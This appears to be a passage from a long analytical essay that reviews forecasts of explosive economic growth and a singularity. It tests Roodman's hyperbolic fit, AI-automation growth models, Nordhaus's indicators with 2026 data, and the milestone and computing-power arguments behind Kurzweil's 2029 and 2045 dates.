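| From 1,000,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
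| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 0.00000002% |

Using annual data after 1950 moves the preferred date by 26 years, well outside the published range, and Roodman said he only mildly preferred the last version. The date is less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. Roodman rescaled the series, changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and the newest by about 1%, and the date moved only to 2050 when he scaled down and to 2043 when he scaled up.

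Starting from 2019, the chance of no explosion in the preferred version is about 1 in 10^69. It is so small because the fitted decay is almost zero. Decay outweighs growth only when output is below about $69 million, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence, and a world economy of $73.6 trillion is very unlikely to shrink that far by chance. But the calculation assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, which is the main thing in doubt.

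Roodman also fitted the equation to other series. The median explosion dates were 2175 for population, 2028 for world output per person, and 2065 for output per person in France, his stand-in for the most advanced economies. Quantities that drive one another should explode at the same time, but he thought the equation suited total output best. It fits both per-person series badly, since a typical simulated history for either one explodes before 6600 BCE.

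### Predicting each period from earlier data

The recorded series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. This is a lenient test, because the simulations vary widely. Of the twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by the year 5000.

A stricter test fits the equation only to data before a given date and then simulates the next observation. If the equation were right, the recorded values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations, in no particular order. Instead, high values cluster together, and so do low ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though each new fit included the previous burst of growth. The four values since 1990 are all low, because growth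 has been slower and steadier than the equation predicted from earlier data. A formal test also rejects the assumption that the deviations are independent.

The high values around the Industrial Revolution support Hanson's and Garfinkel's view that something new happened then. The low recent values are more damaging to a forecast because they are closest to 2047. When Roodman stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data delayed it by sixteen years.

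### Why the standard theory allows an explosion

Roodman considered his equation more than a fitted curve because a similar one follows from textbook growth theory. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. If it invests enough to double everything except technology, output doubles, since there are now two copies of the old economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy produces twice as much, and output quadruples.

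If each input grows every generation by an amount equal to output, each input goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. Output multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49. With technology fixed at 1, it would only double each generation.

Robert Solow's textbook model avoids this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman argues that the steady growth in such models comes from that assumption. When every input depends on output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either takes off or decays. Diminishing returns to research don't easily prevent this. In his example, the exponent φ, which describes how past discoveries affect new ones, would have to be below −9 to make a constant level of output stable. Using data from Bloom and colleagues and measuring research by spending, he estimated φ at about −3.

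### A natural resource that can run out

Roodman's last simulation adds a stock of natural resources to this economy. Sunlight renews the stock by 0.1% a year, and production uses up an amount equal to 1% of output. While output is small, the stock grows, so the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Once output exceeds a tenth of the stock, production uses resources faster than they recover. Explosive growth then exhausts them almost at once, and output falls to zero.

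The collapse is total even though resources have little weight in the model, where output is proportional to the resource stock raised to the power 0.1. Losing 99.9% of the stock only halves output, so for most of the decline the economy produces and depletes resources at nearly full speed, with little sign of the coming collapse. Because the model fixes the rates of investment and depletion, it does not allow for conservation or a switch to another source of energy.

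Roodman hoped that the scenario was unrealistic for that reason. He concluded from it only that models of accelerating growth don't have to end in infinity, so the absurdity of infinite output is no reason to reject them all. He read the long record as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike or crash.

One reader on a forum where the essay appeared was dismayed that almost nobody discussed this simulation, even though it was the essay's first attempt to include finite resources, it ended in disaster, and many people on the forum worried about threats to human survival. This is a fair complaint about the essay's reception, since the projected date of 2047 is easier to repeat than a graph of collapse. But Roodman chose the depletion and renewal rates for illustration, so the simulation does not estimate the date or probability of a collapse.

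### Machines that do research

Roodman named AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but his equation doesn't include AI. His colleague Davidson (2021) supplied an argument connecting AI to explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. He asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At that rate, output would double in under three years, instead of the more than twenty it takes today.

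Like Kremer, Davidson attributes the earlier acceleration to a feedback loop between population and ideas. He thinks falling birth rates broke this loop in developed countries from about 1880. He concludes that Roodman's equation should not be trusted for the period since then, because it assumes the loop still works.

AI that could do any job would restore the feedback loop between output and research. Firms could spend their income on more machines, some of those machines would do research, and the resulting ideas would raise output again. The number of researchers could then grow as fast as output allowed, without waiting for births. Alexander took this idea from Christiano. The date of an explosion therefore depends on when such AI arrives, which cannot be inferred from the history of world output.

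The argument is weaker if sharply diminishing returns to research, rather than falling birth rates, ended the acceleration. In several growth models Davidson investigated, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to respond to output, even with returns to research as poor as economists have measured. He still thinks it reasonable to be unsure of the cause.

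Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out two conditions in more detail. In their first model, machines do all the work, and output is A·K^β, where A is technology and K is the stock of machines. In the notation used for Kremer's model, growth is hyperbolic if

λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

The first term is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. The second, β, is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. If their sum exceeds 1, an economy that increases both research and machines by 1% gets more than 1% extra output to reinvest. The first term is about 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' data, so β needs to exceed only 0.68. If doubling the number of machines can double output, β is 1.

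This condition shows that growth would accelerate, but not how fast it would become. Their second model addresses speed, and it assumes no technological progress at all. An economy that saves a share s of its output can sustain growth of 30% a year if a machine that replaces one worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and the assumption that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough to meet the condition, and Western countries have often saved that much.

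The result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If replacing a worker takes ten times as much computation, the machine costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Published estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. On the other hand, the calculation holds hardware prices constant, although they have been falling for decades.

Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could produce 30% growth, even if only briefly. They count growth as explosive only if output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so that recoveries from earlier declines don't qualify.

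### Objections and stated odds

Growth of 30% a year is far above anything on record, and even China's fastest sustained growth was about 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, because world growth of roughly 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented at the time. His reply shows that growth can exceed past records, but it gives no reason to expect the next increase this century.

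A more serious objection is that some bottleneck would limit growth. It might be a task that machines can't do, a shortage of energy or land, or experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Economists have built models of such bottlenecks. Davidson puts the chance that one would keep growth below 30% at less than half, partly because companies and biological populations can grow that fast. Neither comparison is close, since a fast-growing company can buy supplies and hire staff from the much larger economy around it. Davidson calls the arguments on both sides speculative and says he spent little time on the question.

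Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but they think a lasting restriction would probably require worldwide coordination despite strong incentives to defect. They find other objections too vague to assess. For example, people may prefer human carers or performers, but this limits total growth only if such services make up a large enough part of what people want.

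Economists who forecast long-run growth have been far more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. They were shown growth data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about how it would affect growth.

Davidson concludes that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he gives his actual estimate as about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe that 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson presents it as the overall probability. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give about even odds to widespread automation followed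 by explosive growth by 2100, and they warn against high confidence in either outcome. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible if AI does not replace workers, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

### World output since 2019

Davidson adjusted Roodman's forecast for the recent slowdown in growth. Models like Roodman's imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. In Davidson's version, growth still rises with output, as it has historically, but it starts from the actual average of the previous twenty years, about 3.5%. Roodman's median date for the first year of 30% growth was 2043, and the adjustment delays explosive growth by about 40 years. Davidson put more weight on the adjusted version.

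Output has stayed below Roodman's curve since then. The International Monetary Fund estimated world growth at a little over 3% in 2025 and forecast about the same for 2026. By its figures, output was about 19% higher in 2025 than in 2019, whereas the median path from Roodman's fitted constants rises by 53%. The shocks in his equation are large enough that about 18% of simulated paths grow as little or less, so these six years alone don't refute it, but they extend a run of low values that began decades earlier. Restarting the equation from output in 2025, with the same constants, moves the median explosion year from 2047 to about 2051.

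The AI argument implies fast growth in 2025 or 2026 only if machines can already replace workers across most of the economy. Growth of 3% is evidence that they had not yet done so, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they did.

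## Economists' tests for an approaching singularity

It is hard to predict a growth explosion from today's world growth rate of 3%, because the explosion would depend on machines nobody has built yet. Economists have therefore looked for quantities that should change first. Nordhaus set out several in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he had circulated as a draft since 2015. He took output growth of 20% a year as the threshold and concluded that the US economy was not near it.

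Nordhaus considered two routes to the threshold. On the demand side, information goods become so cheap that consumers shift most of their spending to them, and the fastest-improving sector grows to make up nearly all of the economy. On the supply side, firms replace workers with computers and software that keep getting better. Both routes require consumers or firms to substitute easily between goods or inputs.

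### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio between two goods when the relative price changes by 1%. Suppose an economy produces only software (S) and nursing care (N), begins with one unit of each, and divides its spending equally between them. Total output is

Y = [½·S^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

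which becomes √(S·N) when σ = 1. Now let machines multiply the supply of software while the amount of care stays at one unit.

| σ | Output with 10 times the software | Output with 100 times | Output with unlimited software | Software's share of spending at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.002% |

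With σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 2/(1/S + 1/N). Once software is abundant, 1/S is almost zero and output stays close to twice the amount of care, however much software is added. People would then give up a great deal of software for a little more care, so the price of software falls so far that nearly all spending goes to care.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called the Baumol effect or cost disease, in real economies in 1967. Farming and manufacturing had the fastest productivity growth, and their share of the economy shrank. Total growth is an average of each sector's growth, weighted by spending, so it depends more and more on the sectors that improve slowly.

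### Nordhaus's results

Hanson described a typical run of the supply-side model in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates at a constant pace of innovation because the 10% improvement applies to a growing share of production. Kendiukhov objected that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that accelerates forever from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The distinction matters little with a threshold of 20%, since both kinds of growth cross it.

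The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the six supply-side tests.

| Variable | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Implied time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing | None |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising about half a point a year | About 100 years |
| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falling slowly, except for computers | None |
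| Capital stock relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Rising | Over 100 years |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing | None |

Four of the six tests fail, and the two that pass imply that the singularity is at least a century away. The demand-side test also fails, because consumers have not shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest.

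The ratio of capital to output is a poor test, though. If machines did all the work and kept improving, each unit of capital would produce more every year, so the ratio would fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's exercise every month, drops this test for that reason. It also leaves out direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which are hard to keep current.

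### The tests with newer data

The Stanford lab grades twelve US indicators. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and it saw nothing decisive overall. The two rated as strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets.

An indicator can earn a strong grade without accelerating. The lab compares recent values with the trend's level in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually earn the top grade. The lab says both of these indicators have continued their historical trends.

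The trend in capital's share of income still implies a distant date for a singularity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the share in US private business at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If the rise since 2000 continued in a straight line, capital would receive all income in about 2170. At the much slower average rate since 1950, it would do so in the twenty-seventh century.

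Productivity growth is more disputed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that it had taken off, as Fortune (2026) reported. He estimated growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. But the Stanford lab, which he directs, gave productivity neutral grades in July, with no break from recent levels. Growth of 2.7% would roughly match the US average from 1947 to 1973, so even a confirmed revival would be far below 20%. AI probably did not cause most of it either, since workers used generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

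The evidence on information capital depends on whether one counts equipment or income. The Stanford lab finds that computers and related machines have regained the share of business equipment they had in the early 2000s. Jones and Tonetti measured the share of income going to computer owners. It rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown, as the price of software does in the table when σ is below 1. I find this the most telling of the updated results because it bears directly on the assumption that Nordhaus's supply-side route requires.

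### When automation leads to infinite output

Aghion and colleagues ask what has to be automated for growth to explode. They model the economy as many tasks, each done by people until machines can take it over. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

Near-total automation does not have to speed up growth in this model. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, but growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of income. The few remaining human tasks become expensive as machine-made goods become cheap.

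The outcome changes once humans have no tasks left. The table uses φ, the exponent that describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones.

| What machines do | Result |
|---|---|
| Some tasks, with σ below 1 | No singularity |
| All production, while technology improves steadily | Growth rate rises without limit, output finite at every date |
| All research, but not production | Singularity if φ is above 0 |
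| All production and all research | Singularity even if φ is well below 0 |
| Some tasks, with σ = 1 | Singularity if the automated shares are large enough |

To see why fully automated research can be enough, let K be the stock of machines, A technology, L a fixed number of workers in production and s the share of output invested. Ignoring wear and tear,

dA/dt = K·A^φ and dK/dt = s·A·L

Machines produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more machines. Multiplying the growth rate of technology, A, by the growth rate of the stock of machines, K, gives s·L·A^φ, because K cancels. If φ is above 0, this product rises as technology improves. Technology eventually grows faster than the stock of machines, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of the product. That square root is proportional to A^(φ/2), so growth is at least hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

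Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at around −1 to −3, so automating research alone would not produce a singularity. Automating production as well removes that obstacle, according to the condition Erdil and Besiroglu derived.

With σ = 1, no task is a strict bottleneck, and partial automation can be enough. If output is proportional to technology, the condition is

share of research automated > (1 − φ) × share of production not automated

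If machines do the same share of tasks in goods production and in research, a singularity requires that share to be more than half when φ = 0 and more than three quarters when φ = −2. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

Superintelligence does not guarantee infinite output. Aghion and colleagues describe an AI that improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite. If production also needs physical tasks, output becomes infinite only if the AI can also improve those without limit. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations, and economic growth has not accelerated. The search for new ideas can also limit growth, because a better researcher does not change how many useful discoveries remain to be found.

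Incentives could slow growth as well. In another of their models, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. As machines get faster, each invention becomes obsolete sooner, so investing in the human step pays less. In the extreme case, nobody invests in that step and growth fades.

### How much weak links hold back

Jones and Tonetti quantify the Baumol effect using US data. Tasks are weak links in their model, because the scarcest one limits total output. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. This is somewhat below most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, and those estimates should overstate the elasticity between tasks.

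They first asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at part of today's work. If that part earns a share z of income, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − z)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so making it unlimited and free would raise output by less than 1%. Making all cognitive labour unlimited and free would raise output by less than a fifth, if that labour is assumed to be a third of the economy. The second result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution (σ), and with σ = 0.75 output would more than triple.

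Jones and Tonetti's history of automation also explains why machines could transform work without accelerating growth. At a given type of task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US firms had automated nothing further after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Automation has therefore been necessary just to keep growth steady. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic.

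They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the current trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry and eventually take over every task, incomes become infinite around 2060. But this second simulation already overestimates growth. It starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the recent US rate, and passes 6% by 2030.

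### Whether present data can reveal a future break

In a forum thread with the same title as Nordhaus's paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, one reader objected that a threshold effect is almost by definition invisible in present data. If growth changes only after machines can do nearly everything, both sides expect slow growth beforehand. Jones and Tonetti's results support this objection. In their slower simulation, an economy that will automate every task and one that never automates the last 3% follow nearly the same path for 75 years. Growth then explodes in the first economy and slows almost to a halt in the second.

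Even smooth acceleration would be hard to detect early. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) raises this problem for growth driven by AI research, but it also arises in ordinary economic data. A hyperbola with b = 1 that starts at 2% growth, 50 years before the singularity, averages 2.2%, 2.9% and 4.1% growth in its first three decades. Annual US growth varies by about two percentage points, so a ten-year average is uncertain by roughly 0.6 points. The first decade would look like steady growth, and the acceleration would become unmistakable only in the third, which ends with 20 years left.

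Commenters on *Are we approaching the singularity?* added that Nordhaus used fairly short records and a model with strong assumptions about technology. One commenter still thought the tests were evidence against an early singularity, and would probably have put the chance of one by 2100 below half based on broad economic arguments alone. The tests are strong evidence against a gradual acceleration already well under way, but only weak evidence against a sudden one.

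Indicators that reflect expectations could give more warning. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise before growth does. The Stanford lab rated real interest rates as mild evidence in July 2026, though government borrowing can also raise them. Company spending is a more direct sign. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that this spending makes sense if the firms foresee a possible boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The firms may be wrong, and a rise of that size in one sector would still be much less than a singularity.

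### How long a bottleneck lasts

A bottleneck delays an explosion only while some essential task still needs people. Economists and AI optimists often agree on this but disagree about how long the delay will last. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects a long delay because most of these weak links must be automated before growth speeds up. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, replies that automation will come much sooner and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

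Recent theory supports both positions, depending on what it assumes about the last tasks to be automated. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), economic activity generates data, which firms use to automate more tasks. This loop completes automation in finite time, and output becomes infinite. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. By contrast, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks might cost an infinite amount to automate, so people remain necessary however much computing power there is. None of these models can establish whether such tasks exist, which depends on robots, materials and what people are willing to accept from machines.

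Growth could exceed Nordhaus's threshold even if a permanent bottleneck kept output finite. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and could never do the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3 and 20-fold with σ = 0.5. A 3.6-fold rise would add 4.4% a year if spread over thirty years. If it happened in five years, output would grow 29% a year, then slow to the pace at which people improve at the remaining tasks. For this reason, Coey (2025) argues that low long-run growth is compatible with a radical change in living standards, and that the size of the productivity gains in each sector matters more than whether total growth eventually stagnates.

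## Evolutionary milestones, computing power and Kurzweil's 2045

The best-known date for a singularity, 2045, comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argued that the time between great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, keeps shrinking, and he combined this with the falling price of computation. He relied little on economic data for the date.

Kurzweil explains both trends with one principle from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the results of each stage to create the next. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. He writes in his book that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. Ten doublings give about 20,000 years of progress if each whole decade is counted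 at its final rate, and about 15,000 if the rate rises smoothly.

The arguments from evolutionary milestones and from computing power need separate treatment because they rest on different measures. Nobody has a way to convert calculations per dollar into a number of milestones as important as the invention of writing.

### The milestone plot

Kurzweil plots each milestone by how long ago it happened, on the horizontal axis, and the time until the next one, on the vertical axis. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

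Kurzweil chose those milestones himself. To show that the line did not depend on his choices, he made a second plot from fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band along much the same line. But the lists are not all independent, because the physicist Theodore Modis compiled two of them from several of the others. Modis also merged similar events into one series of "canonical milestones", which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet.

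Kurzweil's first plot stops about thirty years before his book. The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. He said the plot showed only that change had accelerated in the past. If so, the milestones cannot date the singularity, and 2045 depends entirely on the argument from computing.

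### Hyperbolas fitted to the milestones

Others did use the milestones to calculate a date. In 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, so that a 100-year gap became 0.01 milestones a year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied this step to Modis's series and looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. The result was

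milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. On this curve, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. Milestones came roughly once a millennium in AD 29 and once a century in 1829.

The acceleration is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil had called it exponential. In Korotayev's (2025) comparison in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates and the exponential for 28%. The fitted exponential also implies that milestones now arrive about once every 140,000 years.

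Panov compiled his own list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. They shared no sources, and long stretches of their lists hardly match. Yet Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gave almost the same equation, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Von Foerster's population curve has nearly the same date and exponent. Korotayev had many objections to the choice and dating of the milestones, and says he took the lists seriously only after he saw this agreement.

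He also offers a reason for the match with population. Alexey Fomin calculated that world population grew about 2.8-fold between one revolution and the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. The rate of revolutions was therefore proportional to population, as expected if more people produce more inventions. That might explain the human part of the record, but it cannot explain why the billions of years before humans lie on the same line.

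The 99.9% fit is less impressive than it sounds because it applies to logarithms that span eight powers of ten, and on that scale even large errors look small. In Modis's list, the time between the first stone tools and the next milestone is about 50% longer than the curve gives.

The ancient milestones also barely constrain the date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between the invention of agriculture and the singularity by less than 1%. The estimated date therefore depends mainly on the last few events and on the method. Panov assumed that each phase of history was shorter than the last by a fixed factor of 2.67 and calculated a singularity in 2004. Korotayev used a different method on the same list and calculated 2027.

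### How a list of events can produce the line

Kelly objected that the plot would have looked the same from almost any date. A plot drawn in 1800 would have shown events crowding together just before 1800. Korotayev's method partly meets this objection by estimating the singularity date from the data instead of fixing it at the present, but it does not remove the problem.

Suppose history never accelerates and something equally notable happens every year, but chroniclers remember the recent past best. They record one event from 25 years ago, one from 50, one from 100 and so on, doubling the distance each time.

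| Years before the list was made | Event in a list made in 2000 | Event in a list made in 1800 | Years until the next event listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1200 BC | 1400 BC | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | AD 400 | AD 200 | 800 |
| 800 | 1200 | 1000 | 400 |
| 400 | 1600 | 1400 | 200 |
| 200 | 1800 | 1600 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1700 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1750 | 25 |
| 25 | 1975 | 1775 | – |

Each gap is half as long as the time from that point to the year the list was made. The list made in 2000 therefore fits 2/(2000 − t) exactly, and the list made in 1800 fits 2/(1800 − t). Both chroniclers get a hyperbola with a constant close to Korotayev's 2.054 and a singularity in the year of writing, although nothing has sped up. Real chroniclers may also hesitate to call the last decade or two historic, which would lengthen the final gap and move the fitted date a few decades into the future, where Korotayev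 found it.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected a bias of this kind in his own work. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed breakthroughs in computing at intervals that roughly halved: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable design in the 1830s, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s, and the Web in 1990. He expected the next one by 2015 and infinitely many by 2030–2040. But in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) suggested that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods the further back they look. He added that he was born in 1963 and that his wish to witness the convergence might lead him to notice patterns that suited it.

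The choice of milestones can also straighten the line. Schmidhuber left out the transistor because he considered faster switches a predictable improvement. Modis included it, grouping it with the Second World War, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and Sputnik in one milestone about 50 years ago. Another of his milestones, 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, which are separated by some 200 million years. Grouping older events more coarsely makes the gaps between milestones grow with age, whatever the true pace of change.

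Changing one event near the end of a list of milestones can move the predicted date of the singularity by decades. The last two events on Panov's list are the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. On Korotayev's curve for that list, the 41-year gap between them puts the singularity in 2027. If the last event were instead the Moon landing of 1969, the date implied by that gap alone would be 1986. If it were the first iPhone in 2007, the date would be 2057.

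History probably did accelerate, but records of population and output are better evidence of this than lists of remembered events, which would produce much the same line even without any acceleration. Comparing lists compiled centuries apart would be a fairer test, since a real acceleration should appear at the same dates in all of them.

### The milestones as a turning point

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the series Kurzweil borrowed. According to Korotayev, Modis thinks complexity grew fastest around 2000, at the midpoint of an S-curve, and that its growth will now slow. If the slowdown exactly mirrored the speed-up, milestones corresponding to those of 1950, 1900 and 1775 would come in 2050, 2100 and 2225. Korotayev's hyperbola, continued from Modis's last milestone in 1995, puts the next four milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026.

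These forecasts differ widely, but they are hard to test because neither list of milestones includes a rule for recognising a new one before historians have agreed on it. A supporter of the hyperbola could count smartphones, mRNA vaccines and chatbots as milestones, and a sceptic could reply that none of them compares with the Industrial Revolution.

Korotayev does not expect his own curve to continue. World population began to leave its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the calculated date, and he thinks the pace of global change has begun to slow in the same way. He therefore treats 2027–2029 as a sign of a turning point towards slower change. He cites similar views from Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated 1981 as the date of a singularity and considered the years since then a period of deceleration, and from David LePoire, who points to costlier energy and fewer fundamental discoveries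 in physics.

Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from outside the milestone lists. The last gap in Modis's series is 45 years, longer than the 38 years expected from the curve, which suggests a slowdown. But this is only one gap, and Modis could have shortened it by choosing a different event.

### The price of computation

Kurzweil's second argument uses a much firmer measure, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. By his figures, this number doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around mid-century and every year by 2005.

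*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, offers a model of this. Computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and computing power helps to produce more knowledge. W then grows exponentially. If the money and other resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W

where k and c are constants. W is then proportional to exp[(k/c)·e^(ct)], a double exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

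His curve for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, S, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

To turn this curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain takes 10^16 calculations a second, and that a more detailed simulation of every neuron and connection takes about 10^19. At the lower figure, ten billion human brains together perform 10^26 calculations a second. On the curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in about 2023. One cent buys the same amount in 2037, and $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049.

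### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

In 1999, Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He defined this as passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. In the 2005 book, he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers to do so by 2020. The software would come from copying the brain. He said the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and concluded that researchers would have good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Adding a few years to combine the hardware and software gives the end of that decade.

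Kurzweil's argument for the later date has more steps, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He predicts that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines will match all living human brains. Kurzweil says this will not yet be a singularity, because it will not expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second and each year's new machines to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, which he considers profound enough.

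Kurzweil presents 2045 as his own choice, saying in an interview on his website, "I set the date for the Singularity". AI Impacts could not see why machines with a billion times the computing power of human brains should bring profound disruption when machines with equal power would not. It also noted that he compares the machines built in one year with all the brains alive, and that he never compares progress in software with progress in hardware.

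The steps do not fit Kurzweil's curve either. Going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 requires computing per dollar to double every five months. The table shows when each year's new machines would pass several possible thresholds if the world spends $1 trillion a year on them. The middle column uses Kurzweil's formula. The last column assumes that computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months from 2023, the pace he reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

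| New computing power each year, relative to all human brains | Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Steady doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2033 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 | 2046 |
| 1 million times | 2042 | 2060 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 | 2073 |
| 1 trillion times | 2055 | 2086 |

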